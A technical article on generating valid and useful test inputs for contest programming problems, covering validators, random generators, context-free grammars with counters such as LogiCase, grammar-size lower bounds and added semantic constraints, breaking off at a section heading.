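# Generating structured test inputs for programming problems from grammars and constraints

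## What counts as a valid test input

A contest-style programming problem asks for a program that reads input in a specified format and prints the required output. A judging system runs each submitted program on test inputs and compares the results with trusted outputs. This doesn't prove the program correct, so the reliability of the verdict depends on the inputs. An input can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers and must satisfy every condition in the problem statement. People therefore write programs to generate the inputs, and the quality of the inputs depends largely on how those programs encode the conditions.

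A problem statement describes the task, defines the allowed inputs (the input specification) and usually shows a sample or two. The inputs that decide the verdict are hidden, and a reference solution, a program that the problem's authors trust, produces the expected output for each. According to *INFORMATION FOR CONTESTANTS*, a leaflet from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the judging system runs a submission on the secret inputs one at a time and stops at the first error. The verdict is either "accepted" or a specific failure, such as a wrong answer, a crash or an exceeded time limit. In *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set*, Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues (2026) ask judges for several reference solutions, written independently and in at least two families of programming languages. They also ask for slow solutions that the tests must reject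 when the problem's authors want to rule out inefficient approaches.

The verdict determines who wins a contest and how many problems a language model is counted as solving in a benchmark. It can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes programs and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the reward is 1 if the program prints the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, call this use of hidden tests "now established". When a correct program gets a wrong verdict, a contestant can complain to the judges, but in reinforcement learning the model is trained on the error.

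### A problem about letters on a tree

Take the following problem. The first line of the input holds two integers n and q, each between 1 and 100,000. The second line holds a string of n lower-case letters, one for each of the vertices 1 to n. Then come n − 1 lines with two vertex numbers each. These are edges, and they form a tree, so exactly one path leads from any vertex to any other. The last q lines hold pairs l, r with 1 ≤ l, r ≤ n. For each pair the program must print how many distinct letters lie on the path from l to r, both ends included. A small input looks like this:

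```
5 2
abcca
1 2
1 3
3 4
3 5
2 4
4 5
```

The path from 2 to 4 goes through 1 and 3 and has the letters b, a, c, c, so the first answer is 3. The path from 4 to 5 goes through 3 and has the letters c, c, a, so the second answer is 2.

A fast solution takes vertex 1 as the root and stores, for every vertex v and letter x, the number of times C(v, x) that x occurs between the root and v. For each query, the program finds the vertex m where the paths from l and r to the root meet, and computes C(l, x) + C(r, x) − 2C(m, x), plus 1 if m carries x. The letter lies on the path between l and r exactly when the result is positive. A slow solution walks along the path for every query and records the letters. It always prints the right numbers, but takes far too long on some inputs.

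The conditions on the input differ in how much of the file one has to look at to check them.

| Kind of condition | In the example | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Format | two integers, then a string of lower-case letters, then one pair per line | a capital letter in the string |
| Numeric range | n and q from 1 to 100,000, vertex numbers from 1 to n | the query `0 4` |
| Count | n letters, n − 1 edges, q queries | n = 5 followed by five edges |
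| Global structure | the edges form a tree | the edges 1–2, 1–3, 3–4, 3–2 |

A checker can detect a format error as soon as it reaches it. The range of vertex numbers and the number of edge lines depend on n, so the checker must store n from the first line. The tree condition depends on all the edges together. In the last row of the table, each edge is valid by itself and there are four edges, as n = 5 requires, but they do not form a tree.

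An invariant is a condition that every allowed input satisfies, and an input is valid if it satisfies the format and all the invariants. *Test cases*, a manual page for the C++ test-writing framework tcframe, gives the same rule: an input that violates any constraint is invalid. Verhoeff and colleagues state that the problem's author must check the input and that contestants need not. Contestants may therefore assume the input is valid, and a correct program may do anything on an invalid one.

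### Generators and validators

A generator is a program that turns random choices, and sometimes parameters such as n, into a test input. A simple generator for the example's edges goes through the vertices i = 2, 3, …, n, and for each one picks a random vertex p from 1 to i − 1 and prints the pair `p i`. Each new vertex connects to exactly one earlier vertex, so the result is always a tree.

The support of a generator is the set of inputs it can produce with probability above zero. Its distribution is the probability of each input. The line 1–2–3–…–n is in the support of the simple generator, but it comes up only if every vertex i after the first picks i − 1, which has probability 1/(n − 1)!. That is one in 362,880 for n = 10, and in practice it never happens for n = 100,000. An edge written as `2 1` is outside the support because this generator always prints the smaller number first, although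 the specification allows either order.

A validator is a program that reads an input and accepts it only if it is valid. To check that the edges form a tree, it can start with each vertex in its own group and merge two groups whenever an edge joins them. If both ends of an edge are already in the same group, the edge closes a cycle and the validator rejects the input. After n − 1 merges, only one group remains, so the edges connect all n vertices.

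Codeforces, a large contest platform, requires a validator for every problem. In a tutorial on writing them, the Codeforces user I_love_Hoang_Yen lists common mistakes in tests, such as a number above its upper bound or a graph that is not connected or not a tree. The tutorial notes that experienced setters make them too, as when an invalid test got into the 2007 ICPC World Finals. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a draft standard for exchanging problems between judging systems, also requires a validator. It provides a folder for deliberately invalid inputs, and at least one validator must reject each of them.

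That folder exists because validators have bugs too. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model searches for inputs that break submitted programs. It first attacks its own validator with illegal inputs that a loose validator would accept and with legal but odd ones that a validator would reject if it were too strict. In the example, n = 1 would be a good candidate for the second attack, since the file then has no edge lines.

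Global conditions are the easiest to leave out. The guidelines by Verhoeff and colleagues work through a contest problem whose statement guarantees that neither of two jagged curves crosses itself. Their list of what the validator must check includes the ranges, the number of lines and the left-to-right order of the points, but not self-intersection. Sometimes the check is itself a hard problem. Shi and colleagues mention a statement that guarantees a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every vertex exactly once. They brought in human experts for such validators and for similarly difficult output checks, in under 5% of cases.

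### Well-formed, valid, useful

An input is well-formed if it satisfies the format, regardless of what its numbers mean, but a well-formed input can still be invalid. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025) illustrates the difference with tables of comma-separated values, where a grammar easily describes rows of fields but the rule that all rows have the same number of fields needs something more.

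Random characters almost never make a well-formed file, let alone a tree, and *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025) reports the same difficulty for highly structured inputs. Random changes to an existing test keep the format more often, but they can still break the tree. If a change moves one end of an edge to a random vertex, the result is a tree only if that vertex is in the part that was cut off from the edge's fixed end. This happens half the time on average, and the odds of still having a tree fall quickly as changes accumulate.

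A valid input can still be a poor test. *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (2025) calls for inputs that are both valid and uncommon, because samples from public sources tend to be valid but ordinary. Shi and colleagues use a sharper criterion for programming problems. They count an attack on a submission as successful if the input passes the validator, the reference solution handles it correctly and the submission fails on it. Whether an input is useful in this sense depends on the submission's particular mistake. The five-vertex input above would expose a program that doesn't count the end points of a path, but not the slow solution, which solves it instantly.

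### How an invalid test rejects a correct program

If the last edge of the small input is `3 2` instead of `3 5`, the format, ranges and count are still correct, but vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle and vertex 5 has no edge. We can consider three programs that are each correct on every valid input.

The first explores the tree recursively from vertex 1 and, at every vertex, visits all neighbours except the one it came from. On a tree this comes to an end. On the ring it goes round until the memory runs out, and the verdict is a run-time error. The second program explores level by level and marks the vertices it has seen. It reaches 2 and 3 directly from 1, takes the path from 2 to 4 to be 2–1–3–4, and prints 3. The third also marks vertices but goes as deep as it can before turning back. It reaches 3 by way of 2, takes the path to be 2–3–4, and prints 2. If the second program happens to be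 the reference solution, the third gets "wrong answer", though it contains no mistake. (The other query, from 4 to 5, no longer has a path to ask about, and the output for it is an accident of how each program fills its tables.)

Invalid inputs can lower a test set's true positive rate, which is the share of correct submissions it accepts. Its true negative rate is the share of wrong submissions it rejects. A submission has to pass every test, so adding a test can only shrink the set of accepted programs. A valid test with the right expected output and a fair time limit won't reject any correct programs, but an invalid one may reject many. A high true negative rate means little by itself, since a test set that rejects every submission has a perfect one.

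Something similar has happened on a large scale. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests, a dataset of contest problems, and mutated existing inputs to enlarge its test sets by flipping bits, raising or lowering integers, and swapping characters. It kept a mutated input only if 30 correct solutions all printed the same output. But correct solutions can agree on an invalid input, as thirty programs that explore level by level would on the ring. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later ran validators over the generated tests and found that about a third failed. For 10,166 of the problems, it also measured what share of correct submissions the tests accepted and what share of wrong ones they rejected. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones.

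Invalid inputs are only one reason correct solutions fail tests. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but CodeContests compared every submission with a single one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that solutions listed as correct failed the tests for 35 of 122 problems. It gives the same two causes but does not report how much each contributed.

A problem with such tests contributes little to training. The method that Wang and colleagues use compares the reward of each attempt with the average over a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the difference is zero and the group provides no training signal. Such tests are also hard to remove afterwards because, as Chambon and colleagues observe, a new failure can mean an invalid test, a solution with the wrong label or an unsuitable problem. They filtered tests, solutions and problems, and kept 2,723 of 12,275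 problems.

### How valid tests let a wrong program pass

With n and q at their maximum of 100,000 and random queries, the average path in a tree from the simple generator is only about twenty edges long. The slow solution needs about two million steps for all the queries and may well finish before the fast one, which goes through 26 letters for each query. On the long line, the average path has about 33,000 edges, and the slow solution needs more than three billion steps. A hundred tests of the largest size from the simple generator would all be valid, but none would reveal that the slow solution is too slow.

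Adjusting the time limit does not solve this problem. By default, Kattis requires the limit to be at least twice the running time of the slowest accepted solution and at most two thirds of the running time of the fastest solution that is meant to time out. If the tests contain nothing like the long line, no limit can meet both requirements.

Suppose a program wrongly assumes that each edge lists the parent first, where the parent is the end nearer to vertex 1. The simple generator always prints edges in that order, so the program passes every test the generator produces. Running the generator longer could eventually produce a long line, though this is extremely rare, but it would never produce the edge `2 1`.

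*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports how often wrong programs and slow programs passed the tests. Its team took 50 problems that a model had apparently solved and manually inspected one passing program for each. With the original tests, 62% of these programs were wrong. After the team added mutated tests and dropped problems with too few tests, 4% were wrong, and 46% were either wrong or too slow. Slow programs probably passed because the inputs available for mutation were short. Codeforces does not show tests in full beyond roughly 400 characters, and swapping characters does not lengthen an input.

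These percentages are shares of the accepted programs, so they differ from the true negative rate. Suppose the tests reject 99% of wrong programs, and one in a thousand of a model's programs is correct. About ten of the 999 wrong programs pass, along with the correct one, so about ten in eleven accepted programs are wrong. Tests that seem strict on contest submissions can therefore be quite lax for a weak model that makes many attempts.

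More tests of the same kind do little about this. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that the tests in CodeContests+, around 100 per problem, are too similar to work well for training. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) reports a substantial gap between random inputs and carefully designed tests on several contest benchmarks. *HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to well-disguised wrong solutions, some of which only a careful, human-written edge case will catch.

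## Context-free grammars and grammars with counters

A grammar describes an input format as a set of rules for replacing symbols, and a program can generate inputs by applying the rules at random. *Fuzzing with Grammars*, a chapter of The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook on test generation, places grammars between regular expressions and general programs. Regular expressions cannot describe many complex formats, while general programs can describe any format, but someone has to write a new one for every program under test.

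In a context-free grammar, the left side of every rule is a single symbol, so the rule applies to that symbol wherever it occurs. Symbols with rules are called nonterminals, and everything else is text that stays as it is. Six rules describe the format of the tree problem from the previous section. In these rules, ⏎ stands for a line break and a vertical bar separates alternatives.

```
<input>   ::= <number> <number> ⏎ <letters> ⏎ <pairs>
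<letters> ::= <letter> | <letter><letters>
<pairs>   ::= <pair> | <pair> ⏎ <pairs>
<pair>    ::= <number> <number>
<letter>  ::= a | b | … | z
<number>  ::= 1 | 2 | … | 100000
```

A generator starts with `<input>` and keeps replacing nonterminals by randomly chosen alternatives until none remain. A short run could look like this, with the two numbers of a line filled in together:

```
<input>
<number> <number> ⏎ <letters> ⏎ <pairs>
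3 1 ⏎ <letters> ⏎ <pairs>
3 1 ⏎ <letter><letters> ⏎ <pairs>
3 1 ⏎ a<letters> ⏎ <pairs>
3 1 ⏎ a<letter> ⏎ <pairs>
3 1 ⏎ ab ⏎ <pairs>
3 1 ⏎ ab ⏎ <pair>
3 1 ⏎ ab ⏎ <number> <number>
3 1 ⏎ ab ⏎ 2 7
```

The result is well-formed but invalid. With n = 3 and q = 1, there should be three letters, two edges and one query, but the file has only two letters and one pair, and the pair includes vertex 7, which doesn't exist. The rule for `<letters>` is the same for every value of n.

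### Stopping the expansion

The rules for `<letters>` and `<pairs>` are recursive, so the lists they generate have random lengths. If both alternatives are equally likely, a string of k letters has probability 1/2^k and the average string has two letters. A stopping probability of 1 in 100,000 raises the average to 100,000, but a string of exactly 100,000 letters is generated only about once in 270,000 attempts.

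Random generation from some grammars may never finish. If a generator expands `<tree> ::= leaf | (<tree><tree>)` and chooses the second alternative 60% of the time, each replacement adds more `<tree>` symbols than it removes on average, and one run in three goes on forever.

Generators therefore need a limit. The simple generator in *The Fuzzing Book* rejects any replacement that would leave ten or more nonterminals still to be replaced, and stops with an error after a hundred rejections in a row. The random generator that Kirschner and Soremekun use as a baseline in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* instead limits the depth of the derivation tree, which has the start symbol at the top and each symbol's replacement below it. Once the tree is three levels deep, the generator picks the alternatives that lead to the shortest completion. *Grammar-Based Test Generation* (Wang, 2012) describes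 YouGen NG, a framework that lets testers tag a grammar with depth limits.

A depth limit also makes some strings impossible to generate. In the grammar above, each additional letter sits one level deeper in the derivation tree, so a limit of 50 levels excludes all strings of more than about 50 letters. That may be fine for arithmetic expressions, but a contest problem needs strings of 100,000 letters.

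### Rule probabilities

Changing the probabilities of a grammar's alternatives changes how often each string is generated, but not which strings can be generated, unless a probability drops to zero. *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* gives an example with a buggy program for the greatest common divisor of two integers. In its grammar, a digit is either 0 or a nonzero digit. Choosing uniformly between the two makes half of the digits this rule produces zero, and the generated arguments include 300, 3000 and 8500.

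A second generator learns the probabilities by parsing sample inputs, so its output resembles the samples. A third inverts the learned probabilities. Since a lone 0 never appears in the samples, inversion makes it very common, and this generator triggers a division by zero that the other two miss. The learned and inverted versions resemble methods in *Inputs from Hell* (Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues, 2018), which aims to generate uncommon inputs from common samples.

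For the tree problem, probabilities can make long strings or small vertex numbers more frequent. They can't make the string length equal n.

### Measuring variety with k-paths

A generator can run for a long time and still use some of its rules rarely or never. In *Systematically Covering Input Structure*, Havrikov and Zeller introduced an algorithm that systematically covers combinations of grammar elements. The associated measure is k-path coverage. With k = 1, every symbol must appear in at least one generated input. With k = 2, every symbol must appear under each of its possible parents in the derivation tree, and larger values of k require longer chains. In the grammar above, k = 1 requires each of the 26 letters to appear in at least one input. Setting k = 2 also requires a `<pairs>` below `<input>` and one below another `<pairs>`, so at least one input must have two or more pair lines.

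Havrikov, Kampmann and Zeller (2022), in *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage*, report that inputs generated this way execute significantly more of a program's code than inputs from generators that ignore input coverage. They also found that k-path coverage correlates with code coverage on a selection of real programs, so it can be used to predict code coverage that hasn't been measured. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) calls full k-path coverage a solved problem for ordinary inputs, in contrast to network protocols, where the generator can't control the other side's replies. *How Good are Input Grammar Miners* uses k-path coverage to evaluate tools that infer grammars from programs or samples, because earlier evaluations were strongly biased towards short and possibly unrealistic inputs.

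These measures all define variety by the grammar's own symbols. Consider two trees on 100,000 vertices, one a line and the other a star with vertex 1 joined to every other vertex. The generator applies the same rules equally often to write either tree, and every vertex number occurs in both. Their k-path coverage is the same for any k. But paths in the star have at most two edges, so the slow solution from the previous section handles the star easily but times out on the line. A tester who wants both shapes has to specify them by some means other than grammar coverage.

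### Compiling the rules into functions

The simple generator in The Fuzzing Book stores the unfinished input as one string. At each step, it searches the string for nonterminals and replaces one. The book calls this rather inefficient. Growing the string to m symbols takes roughly m steps, each of which reads up to m symbols, so the work grows with m². An input with 100,000 letters would need billions of operations.

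It is much faster to turn every nonterminal into a function that writes its part of the output directly:

```
def letters():
    letter()
    if random() < 0.5:
        letters()
```

The running time is now proportional to the length of the output. For long lists, a loop should replace the recursive call, since 100,000 nested calls would overflow the stack in many languages. Wang's YouGen NG also translates grammars into program code, and testers can embed their own code in the rules.

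When grammar rules are written as functions, a rule such as `letters(n)` can take a number and write exactly n letters. This is a small change to the program, but the result is no longer a context-free grammar, because the rule now depends on a number that another rule produced.

### A number, then that many items

One example format is a decimal number n, a colon, and then n copies of the character x. If n has no upper limit, no context-free grammar describes this format. The proof uses the standard pumping argument.

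Suppose there were such a grammar. It has finitely many nonterminals, so in the derivation of a sufficiently long input, some nonterminal must occur again below itself. Repeating the steps between the two occurrences gives another input that the grammar generates, which is the old input with text inserted in one or two places. The inserted text has at most p characters in total, where p depends only on the grammar.

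Let n = 10^p. Inserting only digits leaves too few items, inserting only items leaves too many, and inserting a colon breaks the format. If digits and items are inserted together, even one extra digit makes the number at least ten times as large, while the item count grows by at most p. So in every case the grammar generates an input that violates the format.

Decimal notation causes the trouble. If the count were written as a row of strokes, the rule `<s> ::= : | I<s>x` would work, because each use of the second alternative adds one stroke `I` on the left and one item `x` on the right.

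Contest problems always have an upper limit, however, so a problem with n ≤ 100,000 has only finitely many valid inputs. *A Lower Bound on Unambiguous Context Free Grammars via Communication Complexity* (2024) notes that every finite language has a context-free grammar, which could list all the strings. The remaining objection is the grammar's size, which the paper measures as the total number of symbols on the right sides of the rules.

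For one bounded count, the size is surprisingly small. The digits can be nested, so that each one adds its own share of the items at the far end. For n = 23, the grammar needs these two alternatives:

```
<tens> ::= 2 <ones> <ten-items> <ten-items>
<ones> ::= 3 : x x x
```

Together, these rules produce `23:`, followed by three items and then twenty more. Five levels of such rules, with blocks of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand items, cover every n up to 100,000 using fewer than a thousand symbols.

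The tree problem is more awkward because n controls both the number of letters and the number of edges, and q appears between n and the letters, so the dependencies cross instead of nesting. One workaround is a separate copy of the rules for every value of n, which can also encode the upper limit on the vertex numbers. That makes 100,000 copies of several hundred symbols each, or tens of millions of symbols. A program could generate this grammar, though it is too long to write by hand. A bounded context-free grammar can therefore express counts and ranges, but clumsily.

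### Distinct numbers need exponentially large grammars

Many problems ask for a permutation, a list in which each number from 1 to n occurs exactly once. *Regular Expressions* (Ellul, Krawetz and colleagues, 2005) proves that a context-free grammar for all permutations of n numbers must grow exponentially with n. Gasarch's *A CFL that has a LARGE CFG but a small CSL* gives a short version of the proof, which treats each number as one symbol and assumes that each rule replaces a nonterminal with either two nonterminals or a single number.

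First, all the strings that one nonterminal A generates must contain the same set of numbers. If A could produce both `2 5` and `2 7`, the grammar would still generate the string we get by taking a permutation where A produced `2 5` and replacing that part with `2 7`, even though 5 would be missing and 7 would occur twice.

Second, every permutation has a nonterminal in its derivation that generates between one third and two thirds of it. We can find this nonterminal by starting at the root of the derivation tree and always moving to the child with the longer string, until we reach a child with at most n/3 numbers. The nonterminal we want is that child's parent. It generates more than n/3 numbers, and at most 2n/3 because neither of its children generates more than n/3.

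The rest is counting. Assign each permutation to the nonterminal found in this way, along with the position where its string starts. If that nonterminal generates r numbers, they can stand in at most r! orders and the remaining ones in at most (n − r)! orders. No combination of nonterminal and position accounts for more than (n/3)!(2n/3)! permutations, and there are n positions. Since there are n! permutations, the number of nonterminals is at least

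n! / (n · (n/3)! · (2n/3)!),

which grows like 1.89^n / n^1.5. For n = 100 this is already more than 10^24.

Allowing longer rules doesn't reduce the grammar's size enough. In *Lower bounds for context-free grammars*, Filmus (2011) shows that the square root of the bound applies to grammars of any form, because converting a grammar to the two-symbol form at most squares its size, up to a constant factor. He also extends the result to lists of any length with no repeated symbols. With t different symbols, the grammar must have size at least about 1.37^t / t^0.75, again up to a constant factor. (The printed theorem has the wrong letter in the exponent, which Filmus corrects on his web page.) For t = 100 the formula gives about two trillion, and for t = 100,000 a number with more than 13,000 digits.

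A grammar can come close to the lower bound. *Regular expression length via arithmetic formula complexity* (2020) describes an automaton for permutations with 2^n states, one for each set of numbers already used. A grammar can simulate it with one nonterminal per set. This takes about a million nonterminals for n = 20, which a computer can still handle, but about 10^30 for n = 100.

Filmus shows that repetition also requires a large grammar. If an input must contain the same string of n letters twice in a row, the grammar's size grows exponentially with n. For a string of 20 lower-case letters, the formula gives a size of nearly two million, up to a constant. If the second copy is reversed, the grammar grows in proportion to n times the alphabet size, because the matching letters nest like brackets.

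A few lines of code can meet either condition, by shuffling a list or printing a string twice. Gasarch gives a grammar for permutations with only about n² nonterminals by allowing rules that apply to two neighbouring symbols. The grammar produces the numbers in order and uses these rules to swap neighbours. The context-free grammars are enormous because every symbol must expand independently of its surroundings.

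The permutation result also rules out a small grammar for trees. Suppose a grammar generated exactly the valid edge lists for trees on n vertices. Restricting it to lists in which each line starts with 1 would increase its size by at most a constant factor, because a check with a handful of states can enforce this. The remaining lists describe the star around vertex 1, and the second numbers in their lines are exactly the permutations of 2 to n. A small grammar for trees would therefore give a small grammar for permutations, which doesn't exist.

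This rules out small grammars for *all* valid edge lists, but some of the lists are easy. The simple generator from the previous section connects each vertex i to a random earlier vertex, and for a fixed n a grammar can do the same with two rules per vertex:

```
<edge-i>   ::= <parent-i> i
<parent-i> ::= <parent-(i−1)> | i−1
```

The recursion ends at vertex 2, whose parent is always 1. If the second alternative has probability 1/(i − 1), all earlier vertices are equally likely to be the parent. Every output is a tree, but no output contains the edge `2 1`, as before. *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars* (2016) reports a similar loss with XML, where an element may not have two attributes with the same name. This property is not context-free, as the paper notes, and its tool for inferring grammars from examples learned only a subset of XML.

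### Counters

*LogiCase* (Sung, Aditi and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing parameter to the notation. In its context-free grammar with counters (CCFG), a nonterminal can have an index, which a number generated earlier can set. Each application of the recursive rule lowers the index by one, and a separate rule ends the recursion when the index reaches 1. The paper's example is a simplified version of the input specification for Codeforces problem 1369C. The first line holds the number of test cases, t. Each case has a line with n and k, a line with n integers and a line with k integers.

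```
S   → t ⏎ T_t
T_i → T_(i−1) ⏎ n k ⏎ L_n ⏎ Z_k      T_1 → n k ⏎ L_n ⏎ Z_k
L_i → L_(i−1) a_i                    L_1 → a_1
Z_i → Z_(i−1) b_i                    Z_1 → b_1
```

The lower-case letters are variables, and the generator draws their values from given ranges. With t = 2, a derivation can begin as follows:

```
S
2 ⏎ T_2
2 ⏎ T_1 ⏎ n k ⏎ L_n ⏎ Z_k
2 ⏎ n k ⏎ L_n ⏎ Z_k ⏎ n k ⏎ L_n ⏎ Z_k
2 ⏎ 3 2 ⏎ L_3 ⏎ Z_2 ⏎ n k ⏎ L_n ⏎ Z_k
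```

The index of T has gone from 2 to 1, so there will be exactly two cases. In the first case the generator has drawn n = 3 and k = 2, which sets the indices of L and Z. L_3 becomes L_2 a_3, then L_1 a_2 a_3, then a_1 a_2 a_3, for which the generator draws, say, 4, 1 and 7. Z_2 becomes b_1 b_2, with the values 1 and 2. If the second case has n = 1 and k = 1, the finished input might be:

```
2
3 2
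4 1 7
1 2
1 1
5
1
```

For comparison, Sung and colleagues show an ordinary context-free version of these rules, with the same structure but no indices. It can produce all these inputs, but also many with wrong counts.

The original Codeforces problem also requires the numbers on the last line of each case to add up to n, because each number is how many of the n integers one of the k friends receives. The numbers in this example do (1 + 2 = 3), but the grammar as printed would also allow `3 3`.

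The tree problem has the same difficulty. With the rule `E_i → E_(i−1) ⏎ u_i v_i` and an empty E_1, the symbol E_n produces exactly n − 1 edges, and a range from 1 to n keeps the vertex numbers valid. But the generator draws each endpoint separately, so the probability that the n − 1 edges form a tree is (n − 1)! · 2^(n−1) / n^n, which is about 12% for n = 5, under 2% for n = 10 and about 6 in 10^15 for n = 100. Counters prevent errors in the number of lines, but the tree condition needs something else, such as the added constraints of the generators ISLa and FANDANGO.

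### Short, medium and long tests

In such a grammar, a few variables determine the file's length. Sung and colleagues control the length by narrowing the ranges the generator draws from. If a variable ranges from m to m + k, they use the full range for long tests, m to m + log k for medium ones and m to m + log log k for short ones. For a variable between 1 and 100,000, with natural logarithms, the upper ends are 100,000, about 12 and about 3. Setting every variable to its minimum gives one more test, a corner case.

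The generator produces ten short, ten medium and ten long tests. If generating a long test fails, for instance because it takes too long, the generator tries the next smaller range. If the corner case succeeds, it replaces one of the short tests. The main comparison uses ten of the thirty tests: four short, three medium and three long.

With hand-written grammars, ten tests of mixed lengths caught 83.40% of the wrong submissions, compared with 71.06% for ten short tests and 78.20% for ten long ones. All thirty tests together caught 88.12%. Twenty short and long tests caught 86.75%, compared with 83.33% for twenty medium and long ones, which suggests that tiny inputs expose mistakes that large random ones miss.

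### The LogiCase experiment

Someone still has to write a grammar for each problem. Sung and colleagues wrote 1,500 grammars by hand for problems from CodeContests and used 1,200 of them to fine-tune two copies of CodeT5, a language model for code. One copy translates an input specification into a grammar, and the other into constraints such as 1 ≤ n ≤ 100.

Of the 300 problems kept for evaluation, six were dropped because the dataset had no wrong submissions for them, and another 23 because the implementation could not fully handle their combinatorial conditions. The remaining 271 are classed as easy, normal or hard by the form of their hand-written grammars. An easy grammar (159 problems) has only variables, a normal one (101) has one nonterminal that needs counting, and a hard one (11) has more than one. Problem 1369C, with its three counters, would be hard. Whether the input contains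 a tree or a permutation does not affect the level.

For comparison, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini wrote test inputs directly from the specification. They also wrote CCFGs after seeing one or five examples. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of problems for which every test was valid, and the second is the average percentage of wrong submissions that the tests caught. The ChatGPT grammars in the table are those it wrote after seeing five examples.

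| Origin of the tests | Easy (159) | Normal (101) | Hard (11) | All (271) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, direct | 88.68 / 74.37 | 65.35 / 47.57 | 63.64 / 53.64 | 78.97 / 63.54 |
| ChatGPT, by grammar | 83.02 / 70.69 | 72.28 / 58.54 | 54.55 / 49.09 | 77.86 / 65.29 |
| Fine-tuned model, by grammar | 83.65 / 68.47 | 76.24 / 65.32 | 90.91 / 79.09 | 81.18 / 67.73 |
| Hand-written grammar | 100 / 81.51 | 100 / 85.67 | 100 / 90.00 | 100 / 83.40 |

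The fine-tuned model's lead over direct output is small: it produced fully valid test sets for 220 problems, and ChatGPT did so for 214. Direct output is better by both measures on easy specifications, which makes sense when the input is just a few numbers and a grammar has little to organise. The gap on hard specifications is large but based on only eleven problems, of which the fine-tuned model produced valid sets for ten and ChatGPT for seven. The most informative comparison is on the 101 normal problems, where the grammars caught 65.32% of the wrong submissions and direct output caught 47.57%.

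The scoring favours the grammars somewhat, because one invalid test gives the whole set for a problem a score of zero. ChatGPT's individual tests were valid 91.38% of the time, the highest figure among the automatic methods, but its errors were spread over many problems. With a good validator, one could discard the bad tests and keep the rest. The fine-tuned model's errors cluster by problem, since a correct grammar yields only valid tests and a wrong one usually fails completely. Its share of valid tests (82.32%) is therefore close to its share of fully valid sets. On problems with fully valid sets, the tests caught about 80% of the wrong submissions with direct output and about 83% with the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model leads by 4.2 points overall. Roughly 1.8 of those points come from its larger number of fully valid sets and 2.4 from the higher catch rate within them, although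 the two catch rates are averaged over different sets of problems.

A test counts as valid if the hand-written grammar can parse it, so the 100% in the last row is true by definition. Sung and colleagues accepted a hand-written grammar only if it could parse all of the problem's public and private tests in CodeContests. This rules out grammars that are too strict, but a grammar missing a sum or tree condition would still parse those tests. The experiment also doesn't measure how many correct submissions pass. It takes the most common output of up to ten correct programs as the right answer, then runs up to ten wrong programs. If a loose grammar produced an invalid input, a wrong program's failure on it could still count as a detected error.

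Parsing also gives a rough check on the range of inputs a grammar can generate. Sung and colleagues call a grammar general if it can parse all the tests that the hand-written grammar generated for the problem. The fine-tuned model's grammars were general for 81.18% of the problems, and both general and fully valid for 78.23%. ChatGPT's grammars, with five examples, were both for 70.11%. So a grammar that produced only valid tests usually covered the sampled tests too, and few grammars achieved validity by leaving inputs out.

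Mutation did much worse. When Sung and colleagues randomly changed 30% of the numbers and words in the public tests, the resulting sets were fully valid for 45.02% of the problems. The mutated tests that come with CodeContests were fully valid for only 30.26%.

The comparison's figures for the chat models, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini, first appeared in May 2025 and are unchanged in the version of *LogiCase* in a conference volume that August. They are poor evidence of how well the chat models of late 2026 can write test inputs or grammars. The fine-tuned model is not strong either. Its share of fully valid sets fell from 81.18% to 18.82% when there was only one candidate grammar per problem instead of ten to choose from.

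### Two translations that failed

Sung and colleagues describe two problems where the fine-tuned model went wrong. In one of them, Codeforces 139D, the input is a positive integer with at most 10^5 digits. The model's grammar was correct, but it gave the constraint as "Thenumberdoesnotexceed10^5." instead of a formula, so a generator couldn't use it. It also dropped the word "digits". Sung and colleagues attribute the error to the training data, in which most limits appear as formulas. But the formula they give as the expected answer, n ≤ 10^5, also limits the number itself instead of its digit count. It would allow numbers of at most six digits, while the problem allows 100,000 digits. If this is more than a slip in the write-up, tests from the hand-written grammar would contain no long numbers, and all of them would still count as valid.

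In Codeforces 103C, p lines follow the first one, each with an integer between 1 and n. The model's grammar repeated the line correctly but used a plain variable, `xi`, while the constraint from the other copy of CodeT5 used an indexed one, `1<=x_i<=n`. Each makes sense by itself, but the constraint applies to a variable that doesn't occur in the grammar, so the numbers in the p lines have no limits. To fix this, the paper proposes more varied training data and a uniform way of writing variables.

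## Grammars with added constraints

A counter can fix the number of edges in a file, but it can't ensure that they form a tree. One way to express such a condition is to keep the context-free grammar and add semantic constraints, which are conditions on the parts of the input named in the grammar.

The running example in *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* is a table file. In a slightly simplified grammar, a file is a list of rows, and a row is a list of fields with semicolons between them:

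```
<file>   ::= <row> | <row><file>
<row>    ::= <fields> ⏎
<fields> ::= <field> | <field>;<fields>
```

The grammar produces each row independently, so files with several rows mostly come out ragged. One constraint rules these out:

```
for every <row> r and every <row> s:
    number of <field> nodes in r = number of <field> nodes in s
```

To check it, a program parses the file and counts the `<field>` nodes below each `<row>` node in the derivation tree.

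Testers could instead attach program code to the grammar's rules, as Wang's YouGen NG allows. The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Constraints* argues that such code is hard to write for several conditions at once, and that it can't both produce inputs and check them. A constraint can do both, so one description gives a generator and a validator. This saves work, but the validator can't catch errors in the description they share. If the author forgets the condition that a graph must be a tree, the generator produces graphs with cycles and the validator accepts them.

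### The tree condition as a constraint

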